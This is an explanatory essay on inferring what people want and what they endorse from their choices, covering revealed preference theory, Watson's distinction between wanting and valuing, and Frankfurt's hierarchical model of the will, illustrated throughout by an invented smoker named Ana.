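# Inferring What People Want and What They Endorse from Their Choices

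## What choices, wants and endorsements are

Preference learning means estimating what people prefer from what they choose, compare or rate. Economists use it to predict what people will buy and to judge whether a policy leaves them better off. AI developers use it to fit a system's behaviour to its users' judgements. Both groups face the problem that people often choose things they disapprove of wanting, so someone who has worked out what a person wants may still not know what that person endorses.

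Ana, an invented smoker, has cigarettes in her kitchen drawer on each of 100 evenings, and nothing prevents her from smoking them or leaving them there. She smokes on 80 of those evenings. She wishes she didn't smoke, and would sincerely say so if asked. What do her 100 choices show about her?

### Reading a ranking off choices

Before the twentieth century, economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and that preferring one thing to another just meant getting more pleasure from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes how economists moved away from that view. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so economists should use only the order in which a person ranks things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference through choice alone, with no mention of states of mind. A revealed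 preference, in the sense that grew out of his proposal, is a ranking of options inferred from what a person chooses when the alternatives are available.

A menu is any set of options open to a person. A choice function assigns to each menu the options on it that she has not ruled out. It can assign more than one option, since ties are possible, and it must assign at least one unless the menu is empty.

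A choice function could still be chaotic. The weak axiom of revealed preference rules out one kind of chaos by requiring that if a person picks x from a menu that also contains y, she never picks y and rejects x from another menu containing both. Amartya Sen showed that the axiom is equivalent to two simpler conditions combined. Property alpha requires that if she picks an option from a menu, she still picks it after other options are removed. Property beta requires that if two options tie as her picks, adding more options to the menu either keeps both among her picks or rules out both. For example, if two restaurants within walking distance tie for dinner, learning that a car is available cannot rule out only one of them.

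Someone who obeys the weak axiom on every menu has a ranking. Suppose x ranks at least as high as y if she picks x from some menu containing both. Any two options are then comparable, because she picks at least one of them from the menu that holds just those two. The ranking is also transitive. If x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then she picks x from the menu of all three, so x ranks at least as high as z. This is because she must pick at least one of the three. If she picks y, then by the weak axiom she picks x too, since she has picked x from a menu containing y. If she picks z, then by the same reasoning she picks y, and so x.

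Suppose nicotine gum is added to Ana's options on one of the 80 evenings. She smokes whenever cigarettes are available, and she chews the gum if the only alternatives are gum and nothing. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom and rank smoking first, gum second and abstaining last. A contented smoker who made the same choices would have the same choice function and therefore the same ranking, because the ranking depends only on the function. The ranking therefore cannot show any difference between the two smokers, including Ana's wish that she did not smoke. She can satisfy the weak axiom and still regret smoking because the axiom tests only whether her choices are consistent with each other.

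The 20 evenings on which Ana abstains are harder to explain, because she faces the same menu and picks differently. An economist could record both options as picks, but the definition above would then make her indifferent between smoking and abstaining, which poorly describes someone who smokes four evenings in five. The economist could also look for a difference between the evenings, such as a visitor or a cough, and count smoking with a cough as a separate option from smoking without one. A third approach is to give each option a probability of being picked. None of these approaches reveals her regret. The count of 20 doesn't show whether she abstained because her wish to be rid of the habit won or because, say, she had a sore throat.

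### A pattern of behaviour or a state of mind

Theorists disagree about what the word "preference" refers to. Behaviourists take it to refer to a pattern in choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that "Standard economics does not address mental processes", and the game theorist Ken Binmore denies that preferences cause choices. On their view, "Ana prefers smoking" is shorthand for what she chooses, or would choose, from a given menu, so it would be confused to ask whether she *really* prefers it.

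Mentalists, such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman, reply that a choice is an action, while a preference is a state of mind that causes choices in combination with beliefs. Their most telling point is that beliefs are needed to explain choices. In an example from Francesco Guala's *Preferences*, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and believes that both are open. Both men go to Bella Napoli, so they make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. A behaviourist can add beliefs to the description, but an observer can infer those beliefs from behaviour only if they already know the preferences. Mentalists also point out that people have preferences between things they never get to choose between, such as which lottery prize they win.

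Even when beliefs are not in doubt, the same act can have different motives. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna declines the last apple in the fruit basket. She might dislike apples, be full, or think it rude to take the last piece of fruit. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. That rules out dislike and fullness and leaves politeness, so observing more choices can sometimes separate motives that a single choice can't. Her choices also violate property alpha, since she picks the apple from the larger menu but rejects it from the smaller one.

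The usual remedy is to describe the options as Erna sees them. If an observer treats taking the last piece of fruit and taking an apple when other fruit remains as different acts, her choices are consistent again. But this remedy relies on what Erna notices about her situation, which is a fact about her mind. Also, an analyst who could split options without limit could make any behaviour seem consistent.

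In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Johanna Thoma (2020) concedes that revealed preference theorists must allow a limited mentalism about how they describe the options, but argues that they can still treat preference itself as behavioural. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) explains why they would want to. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long deliberation, and a theory that leaves the mental causes of choice unspecified covers all of these. It also covers rats and pigeons, to which researchers have applied it. Thoma adds that the preferences in decision theory are too specific to be ordinary desires. People want coffee, but they rarely have an attitude towards coffee in the morning, on a day when they are not running late, with enough left over for a flatmate.

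Others have sought positions between the two camps. A standing objection to behaviourism is that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that revealed preferences explain choices by unifying many of them under one description, without citing their causes. Guala rejects both standard readings and takes preferences to be dispositions to choose, which depend on beliefs and may have quite different causes in different choosers. On this view, a committee can have preferences as well as a person. Guala compares preference to force in physics, a single concept that covers both gravity and electromagnetism.

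This disagreement about what preferences are matters less for Ana than one might expect. Treating the mind as a black box is sensible for somebody forecasting cigarette sales, but it is no use to somebody asking about her regret, which is a mental state. Treating preferences as mental states, as Hausman does, would not be enough to find that regret either. Hausman understands preferences as total, meaning that they take in everything that matters to the person in making the choice. On an evening when Ana smokes, knowing that she could abstain, her total preference is for smoking. That preference already takes her regret into account, along with the considerations that outweighed it. A behaviourist and a mentalist could therefore agree on Ana's whole ranking, and disagree about what kind of thing it is, without either of them having identified what she endorses.

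Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, divides the word "preference" differently, into two natural senses. Fanciullo calls a preference *behavioural* if it reflects everything that disposes a person to act, and *genuine* if it reflects only what actually attracts or repels them. In an example of Hausman's, Jill would rather have wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. Her behavioural preference is for water and her genuine preference is for wine.

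This distinction is real, but whether a want is genuine is a separate question from whether the person endorses it. Jill presumably endorses keeping her promise, and she keeps it even though the wine attracts her. The cigarette may attract Ana as genuinely as anything does, but she would like to be rid of that attraction.

### Desires about desires

Philosophers have a vocabulary for what is missing here, much of it from Harry Frankfurt. It starts with a broad definition of wanting, or desire, as any state that inclines a person to act, whether or not she approves of it or even knows she has it.

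A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or have something. Ana has at least two about her evenings, a desire to smoke and a desire to leave the cigarettes alone. The conflict between them does not by itself mean that she disapproves of either, just as someone choosing between two desserts can want both without disapproving of either.

A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Ana has one, since she would like to be without her craving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a nearly identical case, an addict who prefers not to prefer smoking, as well as an idler who would prefer not to prefer shirking.

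A *second-order volition* is Frankfurt's term for wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. A second-order desire can be just wanting to have a desire. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug, so as to understand them better, but doesn't want to act on it. Ana has a second-order volition because she wants her desire to abstain to determine what she does, though on 80 evenings it doesn't.

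*Endorsement* here means standing behind a want or an action. The word is neutral between theories of what that involves, so we can say that Ana endorses abstaining without first deciding which theory is right. Frankfurt would explain her endorsement by her second-order volition, while Gary Watson would explain it by her judgement of what is worth pursuing. Critics of Frankfurt have asked why a desire should gain any authority from being about another desire.

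### What moves her, what she stands behind, and what is good for her

On most of the 100 evenings, Ana acts on her desire to smoke, and her choices are good evidence of that desire as long as the observer is right about her beliefs. She endorses abstaining, but so far the only evidence for that is what she says.

What is good for her is another separate question. The difference is easy to overlook in her case because she endorses quitting and would very likely benefit from it. But people can endorse things that leave them worse off. Fanciullo points out that a person may prefer to suffer some harm in place of someone else, and that this need not be irrational. Such a person acts on the preference, endorses it, and ends up worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from such cases that no one can tie preference closely to both choice and welfare, because concern for other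 people, views about justice and commitments to traditions all influence what people choose.

One response is to identify welfare with the satisfaction of idealised preferences, the ones a person would have if she were calm, fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. A practical problem is that there seems to be no easy way to find out what those preferences would be. Fanciullo's deeper worry is that an idealised Ana might have quite different interests from the actual Ana, who could be indifferent to getting what her idealised self wanted, or even upset by it. On other theories, welfare consists in material conditions or in a state of mind such as happiness, so neither Ana's choices nor her endorsements would settle how well her life is going.

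That dispute belongs to theories of welfare. What Ana wants and what she endorses are both facts about her attitudes, and an observer can look for either without first deciding what would make her life go well.

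## Deciding what to look for: wanting or valuing

To look for what Ana endorses, an observer first needs some idea of what endorsement is. Gary Watson holds that people endorse what they value, and that valuing something is different from wanting it. He came to this distinction through a puzzle about freedom.

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) starts from the familiar view that people are free to the extent that they can do or get what they want. But this seems to make every intentional action free. A kleptomaniac who steals on purpose wanted to steal and was able to, so on this view he acted freely, although most of us would say that he isn't in control of what he does. Watson keeps the view but denies that the kleptomaniac got what he most wanted, so his argument depends on what "most wanted" means.

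### Two senses of "most wants"

When Ana smokes one evening, "what she most wants" can mean two things. It can mean the object of her strongest desire. An obvious measure of a desire's strength is whether she acts on it, and by that measure she most wants to smoke. Watson remarks that this measure may be trivial. If "strongest" only means "the one she acted on", then saying she smoked because her desire to smoke was the strongest explains nothing. "What she most wants" can also mean what she most values, or ranks highest in worth. If Ana ranks abstaining above smoking, then in this sense she most wants to abstain, even while she smokes.

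Watson links these senses to two old pictures of practical reasoning, and he uses decision theory to bring out the contrast. Each outcome o has an initial value v(o), and each action a gives that outcome some probability p(o | a). The expected desirability of the action is the sum of the values, weighted by their probabilities:

D(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

A rational agent picks the action with the highest total. On Hume's view, we use reason to estimate the probabilities and calculate the total, but not to set the initial values. Plato thinks we also use reason to set those values, by judging how good each outcome is. For him, such a judgement can itself move a person to act, so reason is a source of motivation, as hunger and anger are. Watson agrees with Plato on these points, but leaves aside whatever else Plato meant by dividing the soul into parts.

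According to Watson, anyone who thinks something is good already wants it, but someone can want a thing without thinking it is good. He adds in a footnote that desiring something doesn't by itself give a person a reason to pursue it, or even mean that she thinks she has one.

### How wanting and valuing come apart

Sometimes a person wants something she doesn't value at all. Watson imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Watson thinks the player attaches no value to hurting his opponent, not even a small value outweighed by the value of not hurting him.

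Those impulses pass, but Watson sees no reason why a lasting desire couldn't be like them. He contrasts a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil with a celibate who has decided that abstinence makes for the most fulfilling life. The celibate sees some value in sex, though less than in celibacy, so he loses something by abstaining, whereas the man who blames the devil thinks he loses nothing. If both men feel desire and abstain, records of their behavior would be the same.

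Ana could resemble either of them. She might think a cigarette after dinner is a real pleasure but that her health matters more, so quitting would be a loss worth bearing. Or she might see nothing in smoking except an end to the craving. Watson grants that any desire can give someone this second kind of reason, since an unsatisfied desire is unpleasant and gets in the way of other things. But it is a reason to get rid of the desire, and tranquillisers or a cold shower might do that as well as satisfying it would. If Ana were after only relief, anything that ended the craving as completely would suit her just as well. Her choice of cigarettes over nicotine gum is some evidence that she is after something more, though the gum may just relieve her less.

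Watson suspects that people rarely want something they see no value in. Even a man who thinks his desires are evil might have to admit that indulging them would be pleasant, though Watson isn't sure of this, since someone racked with anxiety about indulging a desire may get no pleasure from it. His argument can still hold if such cases are rare, because wanting and valuing more commonly differ in another way: a person may value two things and feel more strongly drawn to the one she values less, as when she stays up watching television before an exam even though she values doing well more.

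Appetite and value are not always opposed. Watson points out that people value some activities only because they have the appetites that go with them. Most people would feel they had lost something if a capsule replaced dinner and they never felt hungry again. Watson also gives the example of tobacco. Inhaling the smoke of a burning weed after a fine meal must seem incomprehensible to someone who has never craved it, but a contented smoker may value both the cigarette and the craving. So an observer who discovers that Ana smokes because of a craving can't yet conclude that she doesn't value smoking.

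### Where a want comes from

Watson holds that whether a want expresses a person's values depends on its source, or its role among her other desires and aims, rather than on its object. So we can't sort wants by putting health and friendship on the side of value and cigarettes on the other. A person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant, and a single desire to eat can have all these sources together. Describing it as "a desire to eat" doesn't identify which of them it has.

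This is awkward for anyone who fits numerical scores to outcomes, as economists and AI developers do. They score what Ana gets, such as an evening with or without a cigarette, and the source of her want isn't part of that. An analyst may predict her better by describing the outcomes more finely, for example by distinguishing a cigarette after dinner from one on waking. But a high score for smoking would still combine whatever value Ana sees in it with whatever pull it has on her regardless of what she thinks of it. In terms of the formula above, the analyst has estimated some v(o) that reproduces her behaviour, without learning whether her judgement set it.

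An observer can get some evidence about a desire's source. Watson says that the desires belonging to appetites and passions persist independently of a person's judgement, which suggests a test. Suppose Ana becomes convinced that smoking is much worse for her than she had believed. A desire that rested on her opinion of smoking should weaken, but a craving could persist. If she smokes as much as before, that is some evidence of a craving, though it is far from conclusive, because a smoker who never cared about her health would also carry on. The observer must also know that Ana's beliefs changed, and can't learn that from records of what she smoked.

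### What behaviour can show about values

Watson makes the distinction more precise by describing two systems. A person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs and estimates of probability, yields her overall judgements about what to do. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move her to action. She is free to the extent that the two systems agree, so that what determines her judgement also determines what she does. When Ana smokes against her judgement, her own will keeps her from what she values most.

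Agreement between the systems comes in degrees, and Watson says human beings are more or less free agents, "typically less". God, as traditionally conceived, would be perfectly free because his own judgement would be his only motive. Animals have appetites and perhaps passions, but people don't normally think of them as having values that these could conflict with.

None of this shows whether Ana *could* have left the cigarettes in the drawer. Watson admits that he needs a further argument to show that people like her are unable to get what they value, and that his distinction doesn't separate weakness of will from compulsion. In *Agency and Answerability*, a review of Watson's collected essays, Perring reports that Watson later concluded that calling someone weak-willed means saying she fell short of the self-control that others could reasonably expect of her. If so, whether Ana was weak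 or compelled depends partly on the standard observers apply.

Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. He concedes that most people haven't fully worked out such a conception, but thinks that we all have long-term aims and principles we are willing to defend. Together these make up what he calls a person's standpoint. She can reject some of her values on the basis of others, but she can't step back from all of them at once, because she would have no basis left for judging them. Watson thinks this gives values an authority that Frankfurt's second-order desires lack, since those are only further desires, which a person may or may not care about.

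For Watson, to value something is in part to want it, and to want something is to be disposed to try to get it. Valuing and mere wanting therefore both involve dispositions to act, and he concludes that it will "not be easy to draw this distinction in behavioral terms". The difference apparently lies in the person's attitude towards the things she is disposed to pursue.

He still considers behaviour relevant. If a supposed value never inclined someone to act, in appropriate circumstances, that would disconfirm the claim that she held it. Suppose Ana had smoked on all 100 evenings, without hesitation, reluctance or any attempt to stop, while telling everyone how much she valued abstaining. After a while it would be reasonable not to believe her. Her 20 evenings without a cigarette support her claim, at least if her wish to abstain had something to do with some of them. So behaviour rules out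 some accounts of her values but leaves several possible. Mathematical work on reward functions, the scores that models use to represent a person's aims, has proved a similar result.

The constraint is also looser than it first appears. Watson doesn't say which circumstances are appropriate, so someone defending Ana could always say she was tired or under strain. He also requires only an inclination, and people often overcome their inclinations. Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, loosens the constraint further. He judges that a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile, but he has no inclination to take it up. His judgement does motivate him to respect that life, so he would object if someone outlawed it. An observer who looked only for attempts to meditate on mountains would wrongly infer that he saw no value in it.

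Mitchell-Yellin concludes that valuing something takes more than judging it valuable, and borrows a fuller account from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. On Scheffler's account, a person who values something judges it valuable, is emotionally attuned to it, sees herself as having reason for those emotions, and has certain motivations. Ana's feelings, as well as her actions, are therefore evidence of what she values. If she smokes in the evening, regrets it the next morning, and thinks she has good reason to regret it, an observer learns something that her choice to smoke could not have revealed.

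### Judgements that only sound like values

Why not just ask her? Watson describes two ways in which the answer could mislead, and in both of them Ana would be sincere.

Some desires temporarily change a person's judgement of what is worthwhile. At nine in the evening Ana says one cigarette is well worth it, but by breakfast she thinks that was nonsense. Watson distinguishes this from believing that eating is worthwhile when one is hungry, which a person still believes after dinner. Someone whose judgement was changed by a desire is likely to regret its influence afterwards and to think she should guard against it. Drink and drugs can have a similar effect. An observer could try to detect these changes by asking at different times of day. If the answers differ, somebody still has to decide which to believe, and Watson's definition of values favours the answer given in a cool moment.

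Other attitudes come from upbringing. Watson imagines a person who can't bring himself to move away from his family, and another who recoils from divorce although he sees no justification for staying married. People often express such attitudes in the language of value ("divorce is wicked") and feel guilty when they act against them. Watson still classes these attitudes with the appetites, because they persist whatever the person judges. Someone with a puritan upbringing may judge that sexual pleasure is worth pursuing and still feel inhibited. Ana's wish to stop smoking could be similar. If her parents taught her that smokers are dirty, and she feels ashamed each time she smokes but on reflection sees little wrong with it, then the shame would be what she doesn't endorse.

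Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, argues that Watson's test for values can't deal with every such case. Sripada considers a man whose puritan upbringing leads him to judge that sex is sinful, no matter how calm he is. The man passes the test, though we may think his judgement reflects his upbringing and not his real self. Sripada adds that an episode of unbridled lust might do more than cool reasoning to make him realise where he stands. The test also requires that he not be deceiving himself, but if this only means that the judgement must genuinely reflect his self, it assumes what it was supposed to explain.

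In Watson's example, the man sees no justification for his aversion to divorce, and that conflict shows that he doesn't endorse the aversion. Sripada's example is harder because the man in it has no such conflict. Watson (1982) had already conceded a similar problem in *Free Will*. He complains that Frankfurt's theory can't cope with indoctrinated people, who might have exactly the second-order desires somebody planted in them, and notes that his own paper has the same problem.

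Sripada's remedy is to look for what people care about, where caring involves feelings and motives as well as judgements. Someone who cares about a thing also wants to go on caring about it. If offered a pill that would erase the attitude, she would feel some loss, even if she decided to take it. If Ana would feel no loss at erasing her craving this way, but would hesitate to erase her wish to quit, then the wish is much closer to being something she cares about. This test can't settle the puritan's case so easily, since people may care deeply about what others trained them to care about.

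### Does every desire aim at the good?

Many philosophers would object to the squash player example much earlier. They hold that people act intentionally only under the guise of the good, seeing some good in whatever they do, and many of them say the same of desire. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, defends the idea partly by considering what makes actions intelligible. If a man says he is pumping water to make it go a mile further south, we still want to know why, but we would stop asking if he said it would reach children who have no clean water. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them on the roof, and explains only that he thought he would. Warren Quinn imagined someone disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, with no interest in hearing anything. We find these people baffling, plausibly because we can't find any good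 they might see in what they are doing.

If this is right, whether it damages Watson's view depends on what "seeing good" in something means. If it means *believing* that the thing is good in some respect, the squash player is a counterexample to the thesis, because he doesn't believe that hitting his opponent is good in any respect. Defenders of the thesis more often say that a desire is an appearance of the good, which Tenenbaum compares to an optical illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Likewise, hitting his opponent can appear good to the player even though he knows there is no good in it.

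That seems a fair description of what an urge is like, but it leaves most of Watson's distinction intact. Ana's craving makes smoking appear good to her, and she can still judge that it isn't. The gap between wanting and valuing becomes a gap between how things appear to her and what she judges, and an observer still has to find out which of these led to a given choice.

Ana's actually smoking is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because acting on a desire looks more like accepting an appearance than merely having one. On Donald Davidson's account of weakness of will, she judges that abstaining would be best given all the relevant considerations, but she also judges unconditionally that smoking is best, and acts on that second judgement. The judgements don't contradict each other, but she is irrational because her unconditional judgement should have taken all those considerations into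 account. Critics reply that people often act against their unconditional judgements too. Tenenbaum suggests instead that when Ana smokes, she takes smoking to be good without comparing it to anything, and that taking it to be good isn't a belief, so she can still believe that abstaining is best. On either account, the observer who sees her light a cigarette can't infer that she thinks smoking is best, all things considered.

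A stronger thesis would allow that inference. The reference entry *Guise of the Good* discusses Davidson's principle that anyone who judges one action better than another also wants to do it more. If the converse were also true, the strength of people's desires would exactly match their judgements of value, and evidence about one would be evidence about the other. But then Ana would have to judge smoking better on each of the 80 evenings when her desire to smoke was stronger. Colouring might explain some of those evenings. Anyone who claimed that it explains all of them, including any on which Ana says as she lights up that she shouldn't, would be giving the thesis more weight than what she says.

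Other philosophers reject the guise of the good outright. Michael Stocker and David Velleman offer cases of perversity, in which people do things because those things are bad. Tenenbaum answers with Anscombe's reading of Satan, who finds some good in evil, the freedom of refusing to submit. He adds that if badness itself attracted Satan, Satan should also like foul food and badly played music, but he shows no taste for them. Kieran Setiya argues that people who act intentionally must know what explains their action, but that they can think the explanation a poor reason for acting. Tenenbaum doubts that this is possible from the agent's own point of view. Others can see that Ana holds a belief on bad evidence, but she can't easily form a belief on evidence she considers inadequate, and deciding may be similar. The dispute is unresolved, and Watson's distinction is compatible with several ways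 of resolving it. Of the theses discussed here, only the strong one, which is the least believable, would let an observer infer Ana's values from her choices.

### Is the strongest desire what she most wants by definition?

An objection from the opposite direction is that "most wants" has only one sense and Watson has invented the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory is that desires are essentially dispositions to act. On this theory, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and any pleasant thoughts of tea are side effects. From there, one could easily conclude that what a person most wants is whatever she is most disposed to do.

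This disagreement is partly about the word "desire". Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, describe two dominant conceptions of desire, as a motivational state and as a positive evaluation. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, criticises the very broad use of the word, which covers any favourable attitude behind an action, and prefers something closer to the everyday notion. Watson himself adopts the broad use, so he can agree that, in his critics' sense, Ana most wants to smoke.

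He can still hold that there is more to say. By the critics' definition, Ana most wants to smoke on 80 evenings and to abstain on the other 20, but her opinion of smoking may be the same on all 100. The same applies to economists who use "preference" for a pattern of choices. Theorists may define "want" or "preference" by what people choose, but Ana still has an opinion of smoking, which these definitions leave out.

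### Standing behind what one doesn't judge best

Watson himself may have made the most damaging criticism of the 1975 account. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he accepts that a person can fully back an action without judging it best. Suppose that one of Ana's 80 evenings is New Year's Eve, and she smokes in the kitchen with an old friend. She thinks it would be better not to, and she wouldn't defend the cigarette on any principle of hers. But she enjoys it thoroughly, doesn't wish to be rid of the desire that night, and feels no regret in the morning. Smoking conflicts with her valuational system as Watson first defined it, yet it would be odd to say that her own will obstructed her.

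People can also judge something good without valuing it, such as the life of meditation on a mountaintop. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* cites the 1987 paper for the view that valuing something differs from judging it good, and a 2017 work by Kubala for the further view that valuing something doesn't require judging it valuable.

Mitchell-Yellin suggests a reading of Watson that might accommodate New Year's Eve. Perhaps the judgements that make up a person's standpoint have the form "this is worthwhile" and not "this is more worthwhile than that". Ana could then express her values by smoking with her friend, provided she thought it worthwhile. But she may also see something worthwhile in a cigarette on an ordinary Tuesday and regret it bitterly on Wednesday, so this reading risks counting smoking on too many other evenings as an expression of her values.

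Gorman, in *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, would accept that approval can be partial. In one example, Theresa is at work and wants to finish an assignment, write some thank-you emails, and slap her boss. On reflection, she gives the assignment the most weight, the emails some, and slapping her boss none, since it is just an urge that pops into her head. If she drifts into writing the emails, she still partly endorses what she does, even though she had decided on the assignment. If she slaps her boss, she acts on a motive she doesn't endorse at all. Gorman asks when an action belongs to a person closely enough for others to hold her responsible for it, and a little approval is enough for that. An observer who wants to know what Ana endorses also needs to know how much she approves of what she does, and whether she approves more of something else.

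Perring reports that Watson's later essay on Frankfurt distinguishes three kinds of motive instead of two: motives whose force doesn't depend on what a person cares about or endorses, things she cares about, and things she values or endorses as a project, principle or end. Any of these can conflict with the others. On most of her 80 evenings Ana may be giving in to a craving she would gladly lose. On New Year's Eve she may be acting against her better judgement but doing something she cares about, in company she cares about, and a count of her cigarettes would not show the difference.

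## Why a second-order desire does not settle what a person endorses

To apply Watson's account, an observer has to find out what Ana judges to be worth doing, which is difficult. Harry Frankfurt's hierarchical model of the will seems to avoid this difficulty. On that model, Ana endorses abstaining because she wants her desire to abstain to be the one that moves her. An observer with a full list of her desires, including her desires about her own desires, could tell what she endorses without finding out what she thinks is good.

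### Three addicts and a doctor

Frankfurt presented the model in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act, or that would move her if she acted. Her will can differ from even a settled intention, because a stronger desire may lead her to do something else. On 80 evenings, Ana's will is her desire to smoke, even if she resolved at breakfast not to.

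The doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving without acting on it wants a real desire for the drug, not just the sensations that go with craving. He might still sensibly lock the drug away before the craving arrives. He doesn't crave the drug yet, and his second-order desire doesn't require him to. A second-order volition, however, does require the desire it favours. Someone who wants to act on her desire to concentrate on her work must already have that desire.

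Frankfurt also imagines three addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. According to Frankfurt, through that second-order volition he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws from the other. Frankfurt calls this taking of sides "identification". It therefore makes sense for the addict to say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though in a plain sense both desires are his.

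The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. "Wanton" is Frankfurt's term for a creature with first-order desires and no second-order volitions, such as a dog or a baby. A wanton addict may plan skillfully how to get his drug, or put off taking it while some other desire is stronger, but he never asks himself whether he wants the will he has.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt denies that the addict's will is free, since the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But the addict has the will he wants, so Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it.

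All three men take the drug whenever the craving comes, so a record of their drug-taking couldn't distinguish them. A fuller record might help, since the unwilling addict might check into a clinic and the willing addict might turn down a free cure. But the wanton could check into the clinic too, if his desire to refrain happened to be the strongest at the time. No single act reveals how he differs from the unwilling addict, which is that he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

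The model appeals to anyone who hopes to compute what a person endorses. Sayre-McCord and Smith note in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that many people like Frankfurt's account because it explains valuing without normative concepts, such as being good or being a reason. An analyst who could estimate how strongly Ana wants to smoke might hope to estimate in the same way how strongly she wants that desire not to move her to act, and Richard Jeffrey and Amartya Sen both proposed ways of ranking preferences themselves. But Frankfurt places no conditions on how people form second-order volitions. A volition needn't express a moral view, and someone may form one capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. If a volition can be that thoughtless, it is hard to see why it should determine what the person endorses.

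### One more desire in the contest

Watson objects that second-order desires are only further desires, and asks whether someone could be a wanton about them, indifferent to which of them wins. Ana might want her desire to abstain to win, yet not care whether this second-order desire prevails. Adding such desires to a conflict, he argues, only adds more competing desires.

Suppose Ana's desire to smoke has a strength of 8, her desire to abstain has a strength of 3, and her desire that the desire to abstain should win has a strength of 4. If the third desire simply adds to the second, she smokes, by 8 to 7. On an evening when a visitor distracts her and the craving drops to 6, she abstains, by 7 to 6. These sums explain what she does on both kinds of evening, but they don't show that she endorses abstaining on both. To conclude that she does, an analyst would need a reason to treat the third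 desire as a judgment on the other two instead of adding it to the sum. That it is a desire *about* those desires doesn't seem to be reason enough, since a remark about another remark isn't automatically the more authoritative of the two.

Appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same question again. Frankfurt recognized this in 1971, writing that the series has no theoretical limit and that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from continuing it. But he thought the series could end without stopping at an arbitrary point. If Ana wants, without reservation or conflict, to act on her desire to abstain, then her commitment is decisive and "resounds" through all the higher orders. It would be pointless to ask whether she wants to want this, because she has decided that no such question remains.

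Watson calls this reply lame, unless it concedes the point. If "decisive" only means that Ana refuses to go any higher, then her stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment itself makes the desire hers, then the commitment matters rather than the order of the desire. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also finds Frankfurt's stopping points makeshift, and compares them to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which kept paradoxes out of set theory by banning certain kinds of self-reference.

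Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016), he admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and offered a comparison with arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking the total for ever, but if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, she can stop without being arbitrary. Similarly, a person who finds no conflict among her attitudes, and expects none, can decide in favour of a desire and so make it fully her own.

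This answers the regress well, but the question of authority less well. The person doing the sum stops because she thinks her total is right, and there is a right total. If Ana is also trying to get something right when she reflects, it is presumably whether abstaining is worth it, and then the authority comes from her judgement of its worth. If she isn't, the absence of further conflict shows only that her higher-order desires have stopped conflicting.

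Frankfurt calls a person *wholehearted* when she is no longer divided about which side she is on. The craving can remain. An unwilling addict may be wholehearted in opposing a desire he always gives in to, because the conflict is now between him and the desire, not between two parts of him that he accepts. David Velleman doubted that this was healthy. He compared it to Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father and who, on Velleman's reading, fell ill because he acknowledged only the love and pushed the hatred away. In the exchange that Peeters describes, Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person can reject a desire while being fully aware of it. This answers the comparison to repression but not Velleman's other charge, that people who disown a motive often mistake an ideal of themselves for what they are. If Ana says she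 is wholly against her craving, she may be describing the person she would like to be.

### Satisfied, or just tired?

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt added the idea of *satisfaction*, a state of the whole mind that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". This ends the regress because satisfaction isn't a desire. If Ana is satisfied with her wish to quit, she doesn't need a further desire in favour of it.

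People can have poor reasons for lacking any inclination to change. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, reports that Michael Bratman and Velleman both objected that depression or ennui could produce the attitude Frankfurt was looking for. Suppose that Ana stops trying to quit smoking after nine failed attempts. The craving no longer bothers her enough to make her do anything about it, or even wish that she would. By the test of satisfaction, she may now endorse her smoking, though she may simply have given up. Peeters adds that such a passive state fits badly with Frankfurt's own view that a person takes an active part in forming her will. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic to Frankfurt, and suggests that his critics, in asking for normative foundations, have often missed how much he was trying to explain what it is not to be passive about the things one cares about.

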